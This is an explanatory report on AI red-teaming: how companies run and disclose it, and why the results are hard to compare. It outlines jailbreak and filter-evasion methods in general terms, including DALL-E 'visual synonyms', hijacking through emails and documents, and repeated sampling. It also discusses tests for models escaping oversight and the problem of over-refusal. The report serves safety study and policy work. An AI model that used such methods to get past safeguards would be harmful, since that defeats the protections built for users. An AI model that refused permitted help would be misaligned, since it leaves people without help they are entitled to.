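# Why AI companies withhold details of their red-teaming, and how this slows shared testing standards

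## What AI red-teaming is and what a full account of it would contain

Red-teaming is a structured effort to find a system's flaws by acting as an adversary or a careless user would. Companies red-team general-purpose AI models and systems, which can do many kinds of task, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A tester might try to talk the model into explaining how to make a weapon or leaking private data, or might ask it medical questions in a language its developers rarely use. The company then decides which failures to fix and how much to tell the public.

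*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security, using red teams to probe classified systems for weaknesses. By 2003 the Pentagon used the term very loosely. That year, in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, counted mock adversaries, devil's advocates and boards of independent advisers all as red teams. It also listed the ways red teams fail, including leaking findings to outsiders, which made decision makers lose confidence in the team. The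 habit of keeping results in-house is therefore older than AI red-teaming. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but within a year the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

The testers' targets changed in the move. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that computer-security red teams worry mainly about harm to an organisation, whereas AI red teams also look for harm to users and to society. Some discipline seems to have got lost as well. Sinha and colleagues chart a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on computer-security ones, and none of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, the point at which a team and its client normally settle the scope and the rules. (That may partly reflect what researchers bother to write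 up.)

### Two definitions from October 2023

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, defines red-teaming in *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) as a structured process for probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. The Forum adds that this probing often covers data, infrastructure and applications as well as the model's output.

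The other definition, in Executive Order 14110, covers any organised testing to find "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system. Its examples are harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, the Federal Register (2023) published it two days later, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The two definitions overlap a good deal and differ mostly in what they name explicitly. A model that accurately explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen has no defect in the usual sense, since it works as built. The Forum's phrase "harmful capabilities" covers this case directly, while the order covers it as misuse. A chatbot that gives worse mortgage advice to people with foreign names is discriminatory. The order lists discrimination by name, while the Forum's definition includes it only as one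 harmful output among others. The Forum's wording directly covers an attack on the servers that hold the model. The order covers it too, but only because another clause defines "AI system" to include any hardware or software that runs partly on AI.

Neither definition requires an adversary. The order says only that dedicated teams using adversarial methods do the work "most often", and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that this makes the term broader than its security meaning. The order's sentence closely resembles an earlier one in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), but it omits plans and organisations, which the earlier sentence listed as possible targets alongside technical systems. A company can therefore satisfy the order's definition without testing whether its own managers would act on a warning. Majumdar and colleagues think this narrowing is a mistake, because many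 failures of an AI system start with decisions that people made before anyone wrote code.

Both definitions also leave out practical details. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) question the order's wording, asking who besides the developer should take part, with what resources, and how to document and report the risks. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, warns regulators that a legal duty to "red-team" is wide open to interpretation without a shared definition.

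### One exercise, step by step

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs exercises with people from outside the company, as it has done since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The paper is the company's own account, and it illustrates a general method with parts of several exercises, so it can't show how closely any one exercise followed that method.

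Red-teaming starts with choosing which risks to test. OpenAI's staff make the first choice, since they have seen early test results and know where the new model is likely to be stronger. They write a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm with or through the system, by what means and with what resources. Ahmad and colleagues summarize it as a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For cybersecurity, for example, testers might ask whether the model makes it faster or cheaper to find and exploit a software flaw.

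Companies choose red-teamers based on the risks they want to test for. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited 41 researchers and industry professionals, according to the Frontier Model Forum, with backgrounds ranging from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, OpenAI was more concerned about misleading or biased images, which call for testers with different expertise.

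The findings also depend on which version of the model the testers get. A version without safeguards (the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help or acting harmfully) lets testers see the model's underlying abilities early, but it's awkward to use and doesn't behave like the product customers will get. A version with some or all of the safeguards is closer to the product, though it may still lack the monitoring that catches abusive accounts. Only the released system has all the safeguards and monitoring, and by then the public is using it. For a biosecurity exercise in 2023, Anthropic gave experts an interface without its usual monitoring and taught them to write jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

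OpenAI tells testers what the model is, which safeguards exist, which areas matter most, and how to write up a finding. Some exercises let testers explore freely, while others fix the topics and threat models in advance. Testers can send thousands of prompts through a programming interface, while testing through the consumer product is closer to real use.

Each tester records the prompt and the reply, or the whole conversation, along with the type of harm, a severity rating such as low, medium or high, and the reasons for that rating.

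Next, OpenAI's staff judge each example against the company's policies on what its models may do. Sometimes no policy applies, and the staff must write one or change their idea of the desired behaviour. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature, for instance, found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. Whether a reply counts as a failure therefore depends on the developer's rules as well as on the model, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable.

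Finally, a full account would describe the fixes the company made and the repeatable tests it built from the findings. Testers of an earlier DALL-E system got past its block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", roughly, requests for things that look like the forbidden picture, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI also turned the testers' prompts into a repeatable test. GPT-4 wrote many more prompts like them, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether the language model in front of the image generator refused or sufficiently rewrote each bad request. The company could then rerun the test cheaply on later versions. Human exercises are expensive and their findings go stale as the product changes, so much of their value comes from turning the findings into tests that can be repeated.

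### People, programs and benchmarks

In manual red-teaming, people write the attacks and read the replies, as they did in the last example up to the GPT-4 step. In automated red-teaming, software does one or both of these jobs. The Frontier Model Forum describes how Google DeepMind tested Gopher, an early language model. A second model wrote questions likely to provoke a bad answer, Gopher answered them, and a scoring program picked out the harmful replies.

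Each approach misses some harms. Feffer and colleagues report that testers short of time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and left harder ones alone. Automated systems find only what their scoring program can detect, and that program was trained on older datasets that cover only certain kinds of offensive replies.

Red-teaming differs from benchmarking, in which evaluators give every model the same fixed test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* lists the two as separate methods of evaluation. Benchmarks use standardised criteria so that people can repeat them and compare results across models and over time. Red-teaming simulates a particular attacker and is better at finding unforeseen risks.

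In practice, red-teaming and benchmarking overlap. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke failures. One well-known dataset, AdvBench, contains 500 such prompts. When someone runs the same 500 on every new model, these old attacks become a benchmark, and the results can be compared across models. But a fixed set of prompts can't adapt to the model being tested, as a human attacker would within minutes.

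### The six parts of a red-teaming record

Feffer and colleagues turned their complaints into a question bank for anyone planning or reporting a red-teaming exercise. The questions range from the model's version and existing guardrails to the money spent and the person in charge of each fix. Most fit under six headings, which together cover what a full record would contain.

In a hypothetical example, a bank builds a website chatbot on a general-purpose model and connects it to account records so that customers can ask about their balance. The bank worries that a stranger could get the chatbot to reveal a customer's data, so it tests a copy of the system filled with 20 made-up customers.

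| Part of the record | What the bank would write down |
|---|---|
| Scope and threat model | The website chatbot and its link to account records, but not the phone app. The attacker is a stranger with an ordinary login and no inside knowledge, who wants another customer's address or balance. |
| Testers and their access | Four fraud specialists from the bank and two people from a security firm. All have ordinary customer logins, and none can see the chatbot's hidden instructions. |
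| Effort spent | 40 hours each, 240 in all, and 1,200 conversations. No automated tools. |
| Attack methods and prompts | The full text of every conversation, sorted by method: posing as a spouse, posing as bank staff, asking for an address one piece at a time. |
| Results and how the bank judged them | 30 conversations leaked something. A leak means any correct detail from another customer's record. Two people read every conversation. |
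| Fixes made | The chatbot can now open only the record of the customer who is logged in. The testers repeated the 30 successful attacks, and none worked. |

The parts of the account depend on each other. Thirty leaks in 1,200 conversations is an attack success rate of 2.5%. But if 9 of the 20 made-up customers had something leak at least once, the rate counted by target is 45%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who gets one of them without the counting rule learns very little. A report that testers found nothing is also hard to interpret unless it states their effort, because six people finding nothing in an afternoon shows much less than six people finding nothing in a week.

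Fixes for AI models need a closer look than fixes for ordinary software, where a small change to the code often removes the flaw. Sinha and colleagues note that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Researchers have studied doctored images that fool image classifiers for over a decade, but have made little progress on making the classifiers robust. The bank's fix works because it is outside the model, in the rules for opening records. The model is still as easy to fool as before, so another company that connects it to its own customer files may have the same problem. A useful entry would therefore record where the fix was made.

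Nothing in the record has to be public. The question bank allows for this, with questions about who will have access to the reports, when and why, and how the developer justifies withholding or delaying any details. Ahmad and colleagues give a shorter list of things a developer might choose to disclose: the versions tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples. The list doesn't include hours spent or fixes made, though it is only illustrative.

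### Norms and standards

One way developers could come to keep similar records is through a norm, a practice that firms in a field expect of one another without a formal text. External red-teaming before a major release seems close to being a norm. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that labs trying to build human-level AI should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. But this norm is so loose that almost any company can meet it, even by inviting three friendly academics to test a model for a weekend.

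A standard is a written, agreed specification that people can check a practice against. Computer security has at least the beginnings of one for red-teaming. Majumdar and colleagues point to Special Publication 800-53 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, which includes specific controls for red-team exercises. An auditor can compare what an organisation did with those controls.

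The 2023 executive order aimed at something similar for AI. It gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards", along with procedures that developers could follow in red-teaming tests. Such guidelines are between a norm and a standard, since they are written down but the industry has not yet agreed to them. In a case study for the Frontier Model Forum, published the same month as the order, Anthropic called red-teaming "presently more art than science" and said it wanted a standard process that would allow meaningful comparison between models. A standard that allowed such comparison would have to specify at least what access testers get, how long they work and what counts as a successful attack.

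## What companies publish about their red-teaming and what they leave out

The largest US developers publish far more about their red-teaming than they did in 2023. They now usually release a system card with each major new model, a document that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some of these cards are more than 80 pages long. Many other companies publish little or nothing. Even the long cards seem short on the same details, mainly how much work the human testers did and which findings led to which fixes.

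### Six early exercises

Feffer and colleagues also took an early systematic look at disclosure in the 2024 study that produced their question bank. They searched for reports and news stories about recent red-teaming and found six exercises with enough public detail to analyse: Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of Gopher, Anthropic's of Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the public event at DEF CON. Their search couldn't find exercises that companies never mentioned, so the six probably make the industry look more open than it was.

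Only three of the six red-teaming efforts led to any published examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks on Claude 1 so that other developers could try them on their own models. OpenAI and DeepMind published some examples for GPT-4 and Gopher and kept the rest. Anthropic's tests of Claude 2 dealt with national security, and it considered the findings too sensitive to publish. It said it was piloting a way to report them privately to the people who needed to know.

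Information about effort was even less complete. The public could find out that crowdworkers' tasks took them roughly 30 to 50 minutes each and what they earned per hour, but not what the companies spent on experts or computing. None of the six exercises had a complete published cost. Two accounts mention six or seven months of red-teaming before release, but without a headcount, readers can't tell how much work that involved.

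All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to hold the model back. The developers proposed or made fixes, but often left out the specifics when the model was already public. Feffer and colleagues therefore often couldn't tell whether a company had dealt with the risks it found.

They accept that publishing attacks on a public model may give attackers ideas, but they propose a minimum that developers should report anyway. They consider cost figures fairly safe to release. Without those figures, a university or charity can't easily work out whether it could afford a similar exercise.

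### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first commitment was to red-team major new models, both internally and with independent experts.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the 16 signatories had kept their word. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' own wording, and searched the companies' published material up to 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator separately. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest. Nine of the indicators bear on red-teaming or on sharing what a company has learned about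 risks:

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 7 |
| External red-teaming | 8 |
| Red-teaming that covers all the risks listed in the commitment | 2 |
| Sharing non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 |
| Membership of a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Membership of a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
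| Publishing safety evaluations | 5 |
| Publishing the results of adversarial testing | 5 |

The companies averaged 35% on the three red-teaming indicators, and six scored zero on all three. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had public evidence of testing for every listed risk, including weapons, hacking, bias and self-replication.

The average for the four information-sharing indicators is higher, at 53%. But every company got a point for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST set up, whether or not it told the consortium anything about risks. The study also defines information sharing as passing non-public information to other companies or governments, so a company could score full marks while telling the public nothing.

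A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company skipped the testing. Adobe, for example, describes internal red-teaming of its image generator, Firefly, but scored zero for internal red-teaming because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Slightly more companies had public evidence of external red-teaming than of internal, which probably doesn't reflect how many did each. Wang and colleagues note that the companies had promised to red-team their models but, for most of the commitments, had not promised to publish any proof.

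In the commitment on public reporting, however, the companies explicitly said that their reports on significant new models would include the results of adversarial testing used to judge whether a model was fit for release. A company that published no such results came close to breaking that promise, unless the researchers failed to find them. Google and Meta had public evidence of both internal and external red-teaming but got no point for reporting the results. Amazon described human and automated red-teaming, also without giving results.

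Single scores may be unreliable. Amazon's entry for results mentions external red-teaming, but its entry for external red-teaming records no evidence of any. IBM got a point for reporting the results of adversarial testing but none for red-teaming. The broad pattern seems more reliable than any single score. Ten of the 16 companies had public evidence of some red-teaming, internal or external, but only five got the point for publishing results.

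### Late and missing reports

In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety-test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, criticized Google's delay. Some people replied that the White House commitments, in which companies promised public reports, set no deadline for them, which seems a fair reading of the text. But during those weeks, the public was already using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and people outside Google couldn't tell whether the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities.

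A late report matters even more for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run it, users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the Chinese company DeepSeek released such a model, v3.2, in December 2025 with a system card that didn't mention safety testing before release. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept them private. According to the article, v3.2 was unlikely to be dangerous, but a more capable successor with the same omission would be a bigger worry.

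### A count of Chinese releases

The research firm SemiAnalysis has tried to measure how common this gap is in China. As The Indian Express reported in October 2026, the firm reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine include Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of the releases, or 3.6%. For only nine, or 1.1%, was the result available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. (That leaves 13 releases, which the news report doesn't explain.)

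SemiAnalysis counted a test of toxic output, privacy, refusals or resistance to jailbreaks as a result if the company tied a specific finding to a named model. General claims that a model had gone through safety training or evaluation didn't count. This was still a fairly low bar, since one toxicity score on a standard benchmark could qualify even though it doesn't measure what a determined attacker might do. The share of these releases with published red-teaming results is presumably lower than 3.6%.

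However, the firm's way of counting releases lowers the percentage. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), a news report on the count, the total includes 741 product models and 116 research models, and a result for one model did not count toward its other sizes and versions. A company that releases a model in six sizes and publishes tests of only the largest gets credit for one release in six, though the tests may be quite informative about the other five. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank the companies' safety, partly because the companies name and count versions differently.

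The count also doesn't show that Chinese models go untested. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that CAICT's tests have found serious risks but that the institute anonymises most of the results it reports. An anonymous result is little help to someone choosing between two named models, and it couldn't count as a disclosure under SemiAnalysis's definition.

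SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for US developers, so we can't tell from its count how far behind China is. The best-known US companies publish safety documents for some of their major launches, but a count of every size and version of their models would surely be well below 100% too. The firm's narrower finding is easier to interpret. It found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published dangerous-capability tests across hacking, biology and loss of control (a model escaping human oversight). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published tests in all three areas.

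Outside bodies can sometimes supply some of the missing information. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai had reported no results on agent security benchmarks, so CAISI ran its own tests, trying to hijack the model through emails, calendar events and documents.

### What companies disclose about outside testers

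The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers US and Chinese companies and France's Mistral. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathers public documents and surveys each company, and a panel of seven experts grades the evidence. Like the White House study, the index relies mainly on what companies choose to disclose, can't check their claims, and often can't distinguish poor safety work from poor reporting.

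For its previous edition, in late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about outside testing of their flagship models:

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Access and time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Some used versions without refusal training or filters; longest access two to three weeks |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Early versions of the model |
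| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Safety filters off; longest access three to five weeks |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | A version without refusal training or filters; longest access more than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | CAICT | A version without refusal training or filters; no limit on queries |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | No outside testing mentioned | None mentioned |

Readers can't identify Google DeepMind's outside testers, so unlike with METR, one of OpenAI's nine testers, they can't look up what the testers know about AI or who funds them. Google DeepMind said that it chose its testers for their expertise and paid them for their time. The testers selected their own methods and handed over their raw data. Google DeepMind's staff then rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports, so readers get the company's account of the work. Whether outside testers may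 publish their own account depends on their agreements with the company.

All the details about xAI, and some of those about Google DeepMind, come from answers to the survey. The companies gave these answers to a campaigning organisation that was going to publish them, which suggests they didn't regard the length of access or the version tested as dangerous to reveal. Some details may be missing from model documents simply because nobody has a fixed list of things to include. But surveys are an unreliable way to get those details, and xAI didn't answer the next one.

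Meta had changed the most by the Summer 2026 edition, which covers evidence up to 3 June. It published a long safety report on its model Muse Spark, including a finding that the model met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 covered biology and hacking in about two pages. The Future of Life Institute found no tests for biological or hacking risks in the documents for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. For risk assessment, which covers both internal and outside tests, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta got a D+, xAI got a D-, and the other four companies failed.

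The index's reviewers found gaps at nearly every company, including the leaders. Human uplift trials measure whether people do better at a harmful task with a model than without it. No company had run one on the flagship model the reviewers assessed, although Google DeepMind had reported preliminary results from a laboratory trial in its documents for an earlier model. Companies also rarely allow independent audits of their safety evaluations.

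Most companies also don't disclose how outside testing fits into the period before release, when their own staff are already using the model. Only OpenAI did, and it said that testers finished "only after some period of broad internal use". For most companies, the public doesn't know whether outsiders tested a model before hundreds or thousands of employees started using it.

### Two system cards against the six-part record

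The index also summarises the system cards for the two models on which it graded Anthropic and OpenAI: Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Both companies have released newer models since. The summaries cover all the safety tests in the cards, and red-teaming is only a part of those. Set against the six parts of a red-teaming record, they look like this:

| Part of the record | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
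|---|---|---|
| Scope and threat model | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, automated AI research, misaligned behaviour and political manipulation. Eight routes by which a misaligned model might cause harm. | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement and misaligned behaviour. No manipulation tests mentioned. |
| Testers and their access | Nine biology and two chemistry experts; the UK AI Security Institute for hacking. Some tests used a version without refusal training. | SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Some tests used a version that refuses less. No number of people mentioned. |
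| Effort spent | Number of tries for some automated tests, such as five for each of 50 kinds of browser crash. No hours mentioned for the experts. | Number of tries for some automated tests, such as 16 for simulated network attacks, and computing limits for the UK institute's tests. No hours mentioned for people. |
| Attack methods and prompts | Names of the tests and the tools that the model could use. No attack prompts mentioned. | Names of the tests and the tools that the model could use, and a bounty for jailbreaks that work on any biology question. No attack prompts mentioned. |
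| Results and how the company judged them | Scores next to those of other models, and scoring rules for the experts. The experts found the model good at combining published research and weak at new approaches. | Scores next to those of other models and human experts. OpenAI rated the model "High" for hacking but below "Critical", because it couldn't build a complete attack on a well-defended real target by itself. |
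| Fixes made | Attempts to reduce hacking ability during training, and a required level of protection against weapons misuse. No fix linked to a particular finding. | Layers of safeguards, and tests of those safeguards. No fix linked to a particular finding. |

These summaries are shorter than the cards, so a card may include details marked "not mentioned" here. The last row is probably the least certain, because the Future of Life Institute was summarising risk tests and had no particular reason to list repairs.

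Even so, both cards clearly improve on most of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied. The cards name outside organisations, explain why the company reached its verdict, and give scores that readers can compare with an earlier model's. Each company also released the version that went through its final round of tests. Google DeepMind modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round, but it described the changes. Unless a company discloses whether it changed the model after testing, readers can't know whether the published results apply to the model on sale.

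But much of the new detail comes from benchmarks and other automated tests. Expert red-teaming is one of five biological and chemical tests in the summary for Claude Opus 4.7. Figures on effort are also limited to tests where software can count the attempts. In the expert exercise, eleven specialists scored the model against a rubric. The summary outlines their conclusions, including their view that the model needed "significant guidance" to get through a catastrophic scenario, but omits how long they spent looking for ways around the problem.

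US state laws now require some of this disclosure. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are either in force or due to take effect. According to the Future of Life Institute, a large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the company took under its own safety framework.

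These duties would rule out a repeat of the Gemini 2.5 Pro delay for any model and developer they cover. They also cover, at least in summary, the scope and results of red-teaming and some information about the testers. But companies don't have to disclose hours worked, attack prompts, or the fix that followed each finding, and each company decides how much detail a summary needs. Biased answers and bad medical advice mostly aren't covered, because the required assessments concern catastrophic risk.

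## Why red-teaming results are hard to compare

Even if every company published all six parts of its red-teaming record, readers would struggle to tell which of two models was safer. People in the field often call red-teaming immature, meaning that companies haven't agreed on which harms and which parts of a product to test, how hard to try, what counts as a successful attack, or how to report the results. Two careful teams can therefore test the same model and publish very different figures.

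Few people in the industry dispute this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls the measurement science of AI safety "still relatively immature". At a CSET workshop on AI testing in December 2024, people from universities, government and companies acknowledged that red-teaming had no best practices. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a paper by practitioners, notes that the field had yet to agree on what a good evaluation is. Little had changed by September 2026. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outside evaluators said there were no standards for how they work with AI companies or what their reports include.

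Benchmark results are also hard to compare, although benchmarks should be easier to standardise than red-teaming because everyone can run the same questions. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cites a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024. Developers mostly reported results on a narrow selection they chose themselves.

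### Anthropic's 2022 experiment

The 38,961 attacks that Anthropic released came from an experiment in which researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the US, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment in unusual detail, including the decisions the researchers were unsure about.

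The experiment randomly assigned workers to different models without telling them which one they had. The models came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Anthropic built four versions of each:

- A plain model, with one sample conversation to show it how an assistant behaves.
- A prompted model, with 14 sample conversations in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless.
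- A filtered model, which wrote 16 replies each time, from which a scoring program picked the two least harmful.
- A model that Anthropic trained with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for replies that the scoring program rated highly.

At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let workers decide what it meant. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end of each, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. On average, they reported success in about 35% of attacks.

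The researchers also had the scoring program rate every reply, and they used its worst score in each conversation as a second measure. The two measures led to different conclusions about whether larger models are safer. The models with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger according to the program's scores, but the workers' ratings showed no clear difference by size for any of the four versions. The program's scores call for some caution because Anthropic had trained the reinforcement learning models to do well on that same program.

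On other questions the measures mostly agreed. The filtered models were hard to attack, often because they were evasive. The 14 sample conversations made little difference, which surprised the researchers, whose earlier tests with fixed prompts had found that the samples reduced toxic replies. They suggest that fixed prompts may be less adversarial than a person who can respond to the model's output.

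To check the workers' ratings, the researchers took 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest model with reinforcement learning. Three reviewers read each conversation and rated it on the same scale. The researchers then measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which allows for the fact that people who rate at random will sometimes agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

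Observed agreement is how often a pair of raters gives the same conversation the same rating. Chance agreement is how often they would do so if they handed out the same mix of ratings at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement equal to chance, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

Agreement among the three reviewers and the original attacker, measured by kappa, was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes (3 or 4) or no. It was 0.55 among the three reviewers alone. Ganguli and colleagues call this "poor to fair agreement" on what a successful attack is.

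The 0.32 is low partly because Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 0 against a 4. But the yes-or-no figure of 0.49 is also low. If raters counted 35% of attacks as successes, two raters would agree 54.5% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean they agreed about 77% of the time. They would disagree about whether the attack had worked in nearly one conversation in four. If a company then reported that a fix had cut its success rate from 35% to 30%, a change of raters might explain the whole improvement.

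The number of attacks also makes the testing look broader than it was. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Mechanical Turk paid by the task, so some workers reused a template, asking for an insulting word for one group after another. Others asked for bomb-making instructions, but the researchers didn't know whether those workers had the expertise to judge the answers. Nobody tried to get the models to write malicious code. Anthropic's own staff found that simply asking a model to play a malevolent character could produce harmful replies, but the released data don't include attacks of this kind.

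Ganguli and colleagues wrote that most organisations that red-team their systems have "strong counter-incentives to share their findings", because the data are offensive and may reveal embarrassing or sensitive details. They also found no shared norms for releasing such data. They asked academics and people at three other companies for advice. They weighed the benefit to researchers who couldn't afford a similar exercise (the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000) against the risk that someone would use the data to train a harmful model. They decided to publish, but said they had made the decision "in a vacuum" and would have preferred to discuss it in a neutral forum.

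### Disagreement about what counts as success

Evaluators now often use an AI model as the judge because it can review far more conversations than people can. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), GPT-5.2 and human annotators agreed on 97% of 100 randomly chosen replies. This can't be compared directly with the much lower 2022 figures, because it is raw agreement and they are kappa scores, which correct for agreement by chance. If both judges called half of the replies harmful, 97% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.94. If each called only 5% harmful, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.68.

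*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simple example that a judge with good overall accuracy can still make two equally safe models look different. Attacks succeed half the time on both models, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. On the first model, it recognises 76% of the real successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, it recognises 90% of the real successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the reported rate is 60%.

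Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft cite a study in which two automatic judges often labeled one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. False alarms matter most for models that rarely fail. If attacks actually succeed 1% of the time and a judge wrongly flags 3% of safe replies, the reported rate will be about 4%, and about three quarters of the reported successes will be false alarms.

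The requests used in red-teaming can be a poor test of a model's safety. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of the 160 supposedly harmful requests in a published set asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political activities category. The original study had reported success rates above 80% for that category, but a model that answers such requests may be behaving properly.

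Evaluators also disagree about whether refusal is the right thing to measure. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) frames the question as whether the model "did the right thing" with a given input. According to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Anthropic argues that a model could score well by refusing every question about suicide, although someone in crisis may need sympathy and guidance towards human help. The same refusal would pass one company's test and fail another's. Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, and checking AI judges against human experts.

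### How the number of attempts changes the result

Suppose that each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt at a jailbreak has a 2% chance of working, ten attempts have an 18% chance of producing at least one success, and 200 attempts have a 98% chance. Two firms can therefore test the same model and truthfully report opposite results, because the one that tries ten times will probably report that the model resisted the jailbreak, and the one that tries 200 times will almost certainly report that the jailbreak works.

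Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published study that tested two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The study reported that the new method succeeded on 89% of requests and the older one on 31%. But the new method collected 392 replies to each request and picked the most promising one, while the older method got a single reply. With 392 attempts, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

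They then tested repetition without any jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests to a small version of Llama 2, 50 times each, with the model's randomness setting turned up. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. An earlier study had compared 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, and the best reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent success of some sophisticated jailbreaks may come from the number of tries.

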